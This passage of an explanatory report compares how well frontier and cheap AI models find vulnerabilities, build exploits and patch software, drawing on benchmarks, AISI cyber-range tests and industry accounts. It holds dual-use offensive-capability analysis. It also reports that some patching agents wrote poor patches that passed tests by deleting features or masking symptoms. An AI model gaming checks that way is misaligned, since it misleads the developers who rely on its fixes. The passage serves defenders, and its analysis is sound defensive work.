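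The scan does not show that nano-analyzer would have led Fort to the Mythos Preview flaw. He argued that it would have, because the program treats each file separately and had already found the flaw in the right file. But the report would also have had to rank among the 30 to 40 he checked, out of hundreds. In an independent test, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files with two free models, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. At first both seemed to miss the flaw. A rerun found it, but the correct report was buried among false ones.

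Nano-analyzer also missed flaws. Fort tried it on flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found in OpenSSL, and it reliably detected only a handful. Some of the OpenSSL flaws were not found by any of the six models.

### AISLE's own record

Fort also replied to the critics that AISLE's commercial system had been finding new flaws in heavily examined software since 2025, without anyone isolating the code first. Between September 2025 and April 2026, OpenSSL disclosed 23 vulnerabilities in three security releases, and AISLE was credited with 20 of them. These were three of four in September, all 12 in January, and five of seven in April, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. Anthropic received credit for one flaw in the April release, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Two AI systems clearly found the same flaw, but this doesn't show how thoroughly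 Anthropic had searched OpenSSL.

*AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* credits AISLE and Anthropic with three flaws each among FreeBSD's April 2026 advisories. According to Fort, AISLE began searching after Anthropic's main finds had been fixed, so the flaws it found in FreeBSD, which Anthropic had used as a showcase, were ones Anthropic had not reported.

In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg received the results of a Mythos scan of curl that somebody else had run. Of the five vulnerabilities it listed as "confirmed", his team judged one to be real but of low severity, one to be an ordinary bug and three to be false reports. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing". However, other AI systems had already helped remove many flaws from the code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) says that AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had examined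 it before Mythos did, and that their work had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then searched the code and sent 29 reports. Fort (2026) says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that curl's security team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. This is stronger evidence than rerunning models on flaws that were already famous, because the six were real and new, and Stenberg had recorded the other systems' empty results beforehand.

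The comparison still isn't fair, because nobody has published how many runs or how much money each system used. AISLE also has a commercial relationship with curl, whose team judged the reports. It lists curl as a user of its system since February 2026, although that gave Stenberg's team no obvious reason to accept a false report. Curl still had many flaws after these searches. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the release planned for 14 October would fix 22 more, one of them rather significant.

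AISLE's record shows that a good system without Mythos can find flaws that Mythos missed. It is unclear whether cheap models were enough to do this, because AISLE's public accounts are vague about which models it used. Fort wrote in April that AISLE had used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and had got its best results with models from other companies. In June he described them as "widely available or open-source-derived", and said that AISLE adapts models with further training and can run its system entirely on a customer's computers. He did not say which model found which flaw in OpenSSL, curl or FreeBSD, so some may have come from small models and others from expensive ones like Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

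AISLE's human experts also helped design the system, and its researcher Joshua Rogers reported the FreeBSD flaws. As with bug bounty leaderboards, a count of credited flaws can't separate skill from effort.

### Comparisons on more equal terms

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic gave several models one run each at roughly 7,000 places where about a thousand open-source projects accept input. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1 (mildest) to tier 5 (full control of the program). Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, roughly two to four times as many as Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, depending on how one reads Anthropic's counts. If repeated runs were independent, a few runs of an older model might match one run of Mythos Preview at finding simple crashes. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten targets, and the older models did not reach it on any.

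Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser also suggests that Mythos Preview was a real advance. LWN's *Firefox* quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by the model, and that the model was "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Anthropic had already sent Mozilla 112 confirmed bugs found by Opus 4.6, so the older model had evidently missed many. But Mozilla did not publish results from an equally long search with a cheaper model, and it had worked with Anthropic on Firefox's security.

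According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security company XBOW found that Mythos was substantially better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites from their code alone, but that GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it cost much less. The essay also describes an experiment in which a hacker known as LiveOverflow found that small models could find the same flaws as large ones if he ran them several times. He did not measure how many false reports they made.

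Mythos did poorly in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026), which tested models on four programs with 144 known flaws. Each flaw let a user see or change someone else's data by altering an identifier, such as an invoice number. Mythos found 20, or 13.9%, and came 15th out of 17 set-ups. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, found 16.0% for $4.29 a run.

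This result is weaker than the ranking suggests. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own harness, which looks for many kinds of flaws, and used a different method to score its answers. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best harness as in its worst. Semgrep also stands to gain from the conclusion that harnesses matter more than models. Still, the test shows that a model's advantage in finding memory errors may not carry over to finding flaws in a website's rules about who can see what.

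Semgrep did not say which version of Mythos it had tested. Most of the public evidence concerns Mythos Preview rather than its successor, Claude Mythos 5. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and expected its conclusions to hold for Mythos 5 too. None of these comparisons includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

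## How much do several AI models together find that one misses?

Tests on the best-known flaws Mythos Preview found mostly checked whether a particular model could find a particular flaw. Whether a crowd of weaker models can replace one strong model also depends on whether the weaker ones find different flaws. Several studies from 2026 measured this. On a piece of web software, the models together found far more flaws than any one of them, and some cheap models did as well as expensive ones. On the core of Windows, the strongest model found more than the five weakest combined.

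### Twenty-four configurations and one program

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) made the broadest comparison in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They tested 24 configurations, each a model paired with a harness, on the same program, a gateway that passes requests from other software to AI models. They call the program Conduit and keep its real name secret because some of its flaws are still unpatched. Its source code is public, but the flaws were not public at the time of the test, so the models couldn't recall them from published reports.

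The search used DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs. First, a quick search for suspicious patterns picked out about 150 files. A model then investigated these files in batches and reported what it found. Finally, the same model rechecked each report in a new session and discarded any that failed the check. In his first test of small models, Fort had pointed them to the faulty functions, but nobody did so here.

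Galea Curmi and Wilde then checked the surviving reports in the same way for every model. They grouped reports that described the same underlying mistake and had a different company's model review each new one. Finally, they ran a proof of concept, a small program meant to trigger the flaw, against their own copy of Conduit, and counted the flaw only if the program worked. This is strong evidence that the mistakes are real, although Conduit's developers might consider some of them harmless because of protections outside the code.

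Each configuration ran twice. Together, the 48 runs found 265 distinct security flaws and 511 bugs with no security consequences. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI that anyone can download, did best. Its two runs found 160 flaws, or 60.4% of the total, and missed 105 that other models found. Thirty-eight of the flaws (14.3%) were each found by only one model.

| Model | Distinct flaws in two runs | Average per run | False-report rate | Cost per find | Approximate cost of both runs |
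|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 160 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 | $211 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 130 | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 | $23 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 130 | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 | $71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 120 | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 | $165 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 105 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 | $205 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23 | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 | Under $1 |

The first column counts the distinct flaws each model found across its two runs. The cost per find counts a flaw twice if both runs found it, so the cost per distinct flaw is higher than the table suggests, at about $1.32 for GLM-5.3 and $0.18 for Luna. None of the costs include confirming the reports, and some are estimates because the researchers used subscriptions.

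Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, found slightly more than the larger Sol at about an eighth of the cost per find. Sol's reports were more reliable, with about six false ones per run compared with Luna's twelve or thirteen. Both counts are small next to the 28 false reports that Heelan got from o3 along with eight correct ones.

The false-report rates are low partly because the models had already discarded many of their own reports. Later checks showed that the discarded reports included 455 genuine flaws and bugs that the models did not report elsewhere in the same run. The models kept 3,979 genuine finds, so they lost about one in ten by reviewing their own reports.

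The study covers only one program, written in TypeScript, where the memory errors that made Mythos Preview famous are rare. The largest groups of flaws were 68 ways to bypass the gateway's own rules and 55 ways to make it send requests to an address the attacker chose. Models assigned the severity labels, and developers' feedback suggested these were usually too high. The models ran in different harnesses, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's, so the table compares combinations of model and harness, not models alone. It includes neither a Mythos model nor GPT-6 Astra. Both authors work at Georgian, an investment firm that could have stakes in companies the results favour.

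The true number of flaws in Conduit is also unknown. Other parts of the study confirmed 65 more flaws and bugs that no run in the main comparison had kept, so GLM-5.3's real coverage is probably below 60.4%.

### Running one model again

On average, a single run found 68% to 91% of the flaws its model found across two runs, depending on the model. Opus 5, for example, found 67 flaws in its first run and 86 in its second. Only 48 were found in both, so the first run alone would have considerably underestimated what the model could find.

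Two overlapping runs also give a rough estimate of how many flaws a model could find with more runs. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Luna's second run found 106 flaws, including 81 (77%) of the 105 from its first run. If the second run also found 77% of all the flaws Luna can find, the total is about 137. The same calculation gives about 178 for GLM-5.3 and 120 for Opus 5, and all three estimates are far below 265.

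These totals are almost certainly too low, because the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and both runs will tend to miss the hard ones. Still, they suggest that repeated runs of one model soon find few new flaws. This is clearest for Gemma-4-31B, whose second run found all 19 flaws from the first and only four new ones. A hundred runs would cost about $22 but might well return mostly the same 23 flaws.

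Longer series of runs show a similar pattern. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of the Python image library Pillow with the small model GPT-5 mini. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 places in the code. Together they reported 243 different places, of which only 56 appeared in all ten scans. On average, three scans covered 75.8% of the combined total and five covered 85.7%. These are places that the model considered faulty, not confirmed flaws. All ten scans also started from the same list of candidate places, so repeating the scan could not have found a flaw missing from that list.

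Some of the variation between runs comes from false reports. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), the security company Snyk had AI models scan the same JavaScript code in five identical runs and compared their reports with those of its own conventional scanner. Of the 158 reports that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 80 appeared in only one. The unmatched reports could be mistakes, or they could be real flaws that Snyk's scanner can't detect, and Snyk has an interest in the first explanation. False reports can't explain all the variation, because the runs on Conduit differed widely even in the finds that Galea Curmi and Wilde had confirmed.

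### Running different models

A defender who can pay for four runs could run her best model four times or four different models once each. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) compared these choices in *HoF-Bench*, using 95 published flaws in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. They ran each of ten cheap models four times, giving it the vulnerable files but no description of the flaws.

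Four runs of the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws. One run each of the four best models found 68 on average. Twelve runs spread over three cheap models found 70 and cost $66, compared with $128 for the four Luna runs. Mixing models was cheap and helped, but the gains were modest. Simecek and colleagues also picked the best combinations after seeing the results, so a defender choosing a mix in advance could expect somewhat worse results.

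Their statistical model confirmed that repeated runs of one model resemble one another more than independent attempts would. The formula for independent attempts therefore overstates what extra runs of the same model can find. Running a different model reduces the similarity but does not remove it. Together, the forty runs with extra context found 84 of the 95 flaws, and no model found the other 11.

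AISLE built this test from 95 flaws that its own AI system had already found, so the test leaves out flaws that AI systems in general tend to miss. Supplying the right files also made the task much easier than a real search.

### Can a cheap group match an expensive model?

Galea Curmi and Wilde's tables show how much each model's two runs overlapped, but not which flaws different models had in common, so the number that several models found together is unknown. GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.3-Flash (a cheaper relative of GLM-5.3) cost about $104 together for two runs each, half as much as GLM-5.3, and found 130, 130 and 129 flaws. Together they found little more than 130 if they mostly found the same ones, which is fewer than GLM-5.3 found alone, and all 265 if they overlapped as little as possible.

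Only 38 flaws had a single finder, so the 23 configurations other than GLM-5.3 found at least 227 flaws, or 86%. This shows that a large crowd of AI models can find most of the flaws without its best member, which bounty records could not show for people. But running those 23 configurations cost about $2,400 in total, more than ten times as much as running GLM-5.3, so the result doesn't show that the crowd is good value.

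It would also help to know which models found the 38, but the paper gives only the total. If a few strong models found most of them, those models would be hard to replace, like Ben in the earlier example of two bug hunters. If they were spread among the cheap models, adding more cheap models would be the better investment.

### Does a better harness help weaker models more?

In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models different amounts of help on the same program. The first version used a short prompt asking for security vulnerabilities. The second used DeepSec's detailed prompt, which lists common kinds of flaw and gives advice on avoiding false reports. The third added a map of the code showing which functions call which others and where outside data enters. The figures are average finds per run.

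| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

The paper mainly compares the first and last columns. With both kinds of help, Gemma's finds rose by 96%, GLM-5.1's by 38% and Composer-2.5's by 20%. GPT-5.5's finds did not change, but its rate of false reports fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. Galea Curmi and Wilde concluded that weaker models gain most because a strong model can work out the extra information for itself.

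The middle column weakens that conclusion. The detailed prompt helped all four models, but adding the map to it helped only Gemma. GLM-5.1 found far fewer flaws with the map than without it, although its runs with the map also cost about a third as much, so it probably did much less work in them. Chance could also explain some of the differences, because each version had only two runs. GLM-5.1 found 29 and 55 flaws in its runs with the map, and GPT-5.5 found 88 and 72 in its runs with the short prompt. The safest conclusion is that a good prompt helps weaker models a great deal, while extra information about the code may help or hurt.

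Letting a model test its ideas seems to help more reliably. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to write an input that would make a C or C++ program reach a particular point in its code, which is a large part of triggering a flaw. Letting the models check how close each attempt came raised the average success rate of seven models from 19.3% to 36.4%. GLM-5.1, the weakest without the checks, rose from 1.7% to 23.3%, while Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest, rose only from 50% to 55%.

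A harness can also assign several roles to one model. In *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026), copies of a model plan an attack, check the plan, carry it out and judge the result, and the system stores what worked on earlier tasks. Because every copy is the same model, the experiment tests how the work is organised rather than the effect of combining different models. The researchers, most of them at Google, used Google's Gemini models to reproduce known flaws from a collection called CyberGym.

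| Model | Best rival harness | Co-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 37.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro in the better harness beat the newer Gemini 3 Pro in any of the others, so a better harness can make up for a weaker model. But the strongest model also gained and stayed ahead. The weakest model had the largest proportional gain but the smallest gain in percentage points, so whether harnesses help weak models more may depend on the measure.

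When He and colleagues stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from running code, its success rate fell from 31.5% to 14.3%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. More rounds of planning and testing eventually stopped helping. On another set of hacking tasks, Gemini 3 Pro peaked after about 13 rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro after about 17.

### Harder targets

Cheap models may do unusually well on Conduit. In Simecek and colleagues' test, the typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript projects but only 31% of those in C projects, and nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. They suspected that the evidence for a flaw in web code is usually in one place, while a flaw in C often depends on what several distant functions have done.

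*SWE-Test* also included an open-ended search of 11 widely used C and C++ programs. Five models, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, each spent 12 hours on every program, starting from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours. Together they found 13 distinct bugs in six programs. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, found seven, and the others found five, four, two and none. The bugs include crashes, hangs and wrong behaviour, so not all of them are vulnerabilities.

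The published counts give the number of bugs each model found in each program but not which bugs the models shared, so they only narrow the range for what the four weaker models found together. GLM-5.2 found three bugs in programs where no other model found any, and Kimi-K2.6 found four in two other programs, so the group found at least seven. It found at most ten, because three of the 13 bugs were in programs where only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview succeeded. Together, the weaker models did at least as well as Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, the best model, but used four times as many hours. Each model ran only once, so it is unknown how many bugs Qwen3.8-Max-Preview would have found in four attempts.

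The strongest evidence against the crowd comes from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so the models had to work from machine instructions, using a tool that made them more readable. Seven models searched 12 parts of the Windows kernel and its drivers. Each had the same output limit and had to supply a program that crashed Windows for every bug it reported.

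| Model | Distinct bugs | Cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | $92 | $23 |

The five weakest models together found at most 76 bugs, assuming no two found the same one. They cost nearly $12,000, almost three times as much as GPT-6 Sol, which found 116. Adding Opus 5 would bring the group's total to at most 132, for about five times Sol's cost. GPT-6 Sol helped judge the reports, including its own, but a bug counted only if the crash happened again on a fresh machine, so favouritism is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

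The ranking on Windows is very different from the one on Conduit. On Conduit, GLM-5.3 found more flaws than Opus 5, and Luna (in its earlier version, GPT-5.6) found more than Sol. On Windows, Opus 5 found more than four times as many bugs as GLM-5.3, and Sol found 29 times as many as Luna. A defender who chose models by their results on web software could therefore choose badly for an operating system.

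Even Sol, the strongest model, found 67% fewer bugs when Kim and colleagues took away the translating tool. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that GPT-5.5 gained nothing from a map of the code, so strong models may not need that addition, but this doesn't show that they can do without a harness.

The weaker models on Windows looked in the right places but missed bugs there. GLM-5.3 opened 113 of the 154 functions in which some model found a bug, but correctly reported bugs in only 13 of them. It ran almost as many experiments as Sol, about 12,600 compared with 13,300, but caused only 76 crashes compared with Sol's 431. Kim and colleagues also examined 110 finds of bugs that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. In 77 of these cases, another model had read the same function by the same point in its own search and never reported a bug there. Unlike in the Heartbleed case,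 the logs here show that the vulnerable code was being read.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the best remaining candidate for a cheap crowd on such targets, since Sol's budget would pay for about 20 DeepSeek searches. However, DeepSeek found ten bugs in the first third of its budget, seven in the second and only two in the last, while Sol found 43 in its last third. Twenty separate DeepSeek searches might reach parts of the code that the first one didn't, or they might find the same 19 bugs again. Kim and colleagues ran DeepSeek only once per target, so their results don't show which would happen.

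## Can defenders with weaker AI fix flaws before a stronger attacker uses them?

On Windows, GPT-6 Sol found more bugs than the five weakest models could have found together. This is dangerous if an attacker has a model like Sol and the defenders have only the weaker ones, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed or were slow to fix.

### One flaw against all of them

Suppose a program has 50 flaws that an attacker could find, and defenders have an independent 95% chance of catching each one. They will miss two or three on average, and the chance that they miss none is 0.95^50, or about 8%. To have a 50% chance of missing none, they would need a 98.6% chance of catching each flaw, and to have a 95% chance, they would need 99.9%.

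Defenders with a weaker model can go from finding most flaws to probably finding all of them with modest extra effort, provided they can keep searching and every run has some chance of finding every flaw. If each run has an independent 1% chance of finding each flaw, it takes 299 runs to reach 95% per flaw and 685 runs to reach 99.9%. In a program with about 50 flaws, a little more than twice the work therefore raises the chance of finding them all from 8% to 95%. In Simecek and colleagues' test, forty runs of ten cheap models missed 11 of 95 flaws. If the attacker's model can find some of those flaws and the cheap models can't, more runs won't help.

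An attacker can use a flaw that the defenders missed only if he finds it himself. In the example with 50 flaws and a 95% catch rate, an attacker with a 10% chance of finding each flaw has about a 22% chance of finding at least one that the defenders missed. If his chance of finding each flaw is 50%, that rises to about 72%. These figures assume that the missed flaws are no harder for him to find than the others. They probably are harder if his model is similar to the defenders', so he will do worse, but they may not be if his model is much stronger.

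Many systems also have several layers of protection, so an attacker needs more than one flaw. One of Mythos Preview's browser exploits combined four vulnerabilities, according to Carlini and colleagues. Suppose a system has 30 flaws, ten in each of three layers, and defenders again have a 95% chance of catching each one. If any one flaw lets the attacker in, there is a 79% chance that at least one remains. If he needs one from each layer, the chance that all three still have one is only about 6%. Layers help defenders a great deal, provided that a flaw in one doesn't bypass the others.

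### What defenders have that attackers lack

A company that sells closed software can search its own source code, while an outsider usually has only the machine instructions. The Windows tests suggest that this matters, since Sol found far fewer bugs without a tool that makes the instructions readable. But nobody has published a comparison of the same models with and without the Windows source code, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Open-source projects don't have this advantage, because attackers can read their source code too.

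Defenders can also start earlier by searching new code before they release it, when no attacker can use its flaws. The SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found never reached an official release. Defenders have usually missed this chance with old code. Anyone could have searched for the OpenBSD flaw during the 27 years it existed.

Large software companies can usually afford more computing power than most attackers. Böhme and Falk's work on fuzzing suggests that this protects them well against an attacker who uses the same tool, but much less against one with a better kind of tool.

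Crowds of defenders benefit most from being able to protect every user with one fix. If ten teams search the same library, and each has an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw, together they have a 99.9% chance of finding each one. If the library has 50 flaws, they have a 95% chance of finding them all, while one team alone would miss about 25 on average. Ten rival attackers gain less from one another's work because they have reasons to keep their finds secret. The defending teams must still differ enough to miss different flaws, and somebody has to pay them. Varian's model suggests that each company using a free library may leave the searching to the others.

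### Building exploits

Defenders can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, but an attacker has to build a working exploit. The gap between strong and weak models has been much wider at building exploits than at finding flaws.

Anthropic tested how well two models could exploit flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had already patched. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway there another 29 times. If each model made 300 attempts, one attempt by Mythos Preview would be about as likely to produce a working exploit as 138 independent attempts by Opus 4.6.

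Anthropic was comparing its own models, and only on one component of one browser. The test is still useful because both models started from known flaws and a working exploit is easy to recognise. Some of the company's engineers without formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar gap in July when it assessed Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Kimi K3's maker planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The two agencies gave Kimi K3 and other models 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome. Kimi K3 never built an exploit that gave an attacker full control, while the most capable models did so for 20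 of the 41 flaws on average. Zero successes in 41 tries would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so a determined attacker might succeed by trying repeatedly, but could not know in advance whether the rate was 5% or zero.

The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them hurts attackers with weak models more than defenders with weak models. A month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, which is roughly what a defender wants. But defenders with weak models may misjudge what to fix first. Ryan Mallon saw the mistake behind PwnKit but could not find a way to exploit it, and a weaker model may likewise give low priority to a flaw that a stronger one could use to take over the machine. Defenders who face a stronger attacker should probably be slower to dismiss a flaw as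 harmless.

### Chaining many steps

Breaking into a company usually takes more than one exploit. An attacker has to move from one computer to another, gaining more control, and a failure at any step can end the attempt. Small differences in reliability therefore compound. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 96% chance of completing each one, it will finish about 27% of its attempts. At 90% per step it will finish 3.4%, and at 80%, fewer than one in a thousand. For an even chance of finishing at least once, a model needs three attempts at 96% per step, 20 at 90% and 875 at 80%.

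AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" that takes 32 steps to overcome, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

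Open-weight models were some way behind the leading US models, but not hopelessly. In the July assessment by CAISI and AISI, the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model, averaged 11. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

Repetition can work even on a long attack chain, since a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven. But AISI's network made repetition easy because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose defenders notice 30% of failed attempts and shut the attacker out when they do. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would then get in before being caught about 27% of the time, and one that succeeds 65% of the time would get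 in about 86% of the time. Without monitoring, both would eventually get in. Good monitoring therefore makes repeated attempts by a weak model much less useful, but it does far less against a strong model that fails less often.

By December 2026 the strongest models had moved well beyond this test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 uninterrupted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

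Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had expected no public model to solve the network in 2026, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route through it. Expert defenders had therefore missed what the models found.

The test was easier for the attacker than a well-run company's network would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and that no security team was responding to the attack. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start, though the models had no passwords. The network was smaller than most real ones, but it lacked the old, neglected equipment that makes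 many of them easier to attack.

### From a report to a fix

Even if weaker models find the flaws in time, someone still has to confirm each report, write a patch and get people to install it. Using more models to search doesn't by itself speed up any of these steps.

Curl shows how the first stage can go wrong. It stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Stenberg said that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 had described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years, and that many were convincing fabrications written with AI. A fall from 15% to 5% raises the number of reports volunteers must reject for each real one from about six to 19. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the reason to send in guesses. It also removed a reward for careful hunters, which is a real loss if a few of them find the most valuable flaws.

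Later reports were better, but real flaws also created work. The curl team, for example, had to fix 22 vulnerabilities for its October release. A real flaw needs a patch, a test, a public notice and a new release, whereas a developer can close a false report once she recognizes it as false.

Anthropic had contractors check serious reports before sending them on, to avoid flooding developers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this also slowed the fixes. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to relax this review, which would move some of the checking to the developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview, have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since the April announcement. If each takes ten hours to confirm, patch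 and publish, that is a year's work for 50 full-time developers, whereas OpenSSL had one when Heartbleed came to light.

### Can AI write the patches?

The best public test of AI-written patches is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the teams' systems had to find and patch them without human help. In the final, which ended in August 2025, the seven teams together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, or 61% of the total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The magazine puts the cost at $152 per fix, far less than the cost of a developer's time.

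PatchIsland, part of the winning team's entry, was the most successful patching system in the final. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that it repaired 31 of the 43 flaws it worked on, or 72%, and that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand. (All the teams together also patched 43 flaws, but this is a coincidence.) In its designers' own later test, it repaired 84 of 92. It also patched a previously unknown flaw in PDFBox, a program for handling PDF files, and its patch was identical to the one the program's developers adopted.

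PatchIsland runs several AI agents and can use a patch from any of them, so it is a small crowd of patch writers. A crash that can be reproduced on demand is strong proof of a flaw, but there is no such proof that a patch is right. A system can check that the patched program compiles, no longer has the crash and passes its existing tests. But a patch can pass all three checks by deleting the feature that contained the flaw, or by hiding the symptom without fixing the cause.

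PatchIsland's designers saw some of their agents quickly write poor patches that passed the checks, especially in programs with few tests. Because PatchIsland accepts the first patch that passes, most of the accepted patches would have come from those agents, so the designers ran the agents they considered more reliable first. Adding more weak patch writers to such a system could make its patches worse, but adding weak searchers does not, as long as somebody can check what they find.

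These results come from old models patching flaws that experts had planted in C and Java programs. Newer models very likely do better, but a developer who accepts patches without reading them is still trusting the tests to cover everything that matters. Heartbleed went undetected partly because no test sent the program a false length.

### The gap between patch and installation

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not updated. Building an exploit this way used to take skilled researchers days or weeks. In one case, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview little more than the public identifier of a patched Linux flaw and the change that fixed it. The model took under a day and less than $2,000 to produce an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

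Suppose that every 30 days, half of the computers that are still vulnerable install the patch. An attacker who takes two weeks to build an exploit will find 72% of them still unpatched, and one who takes a day will find 98%. The difference matters most for organisations that normally update within the first two weeks, because they used to be safe, and it matters little for those that take a year.

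Defenders can therefore find a flaw first and still be attacked through it. Fixing it makes those who update quickly safer, but it can make everyone else less safe for a while. Rescorla feared something close to this in his paper on whether finding security holes helps. After AISI's December results, the NCSC advised organisations to find and address vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, not days, and to take offline any old systems they cannot patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Many organisations cannot move that fast because they test updates to make sure nothing breaks.

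### Who has the strongest models?

Defenders did not usually face attackers with stronger AI in late 2026, because the companies that built the strongest models chose who could use their full hacking abilities, and they mostly chose defenders. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI's public versions of the Astra models have safeguards against misuse, which were turned off for AISI's tests.

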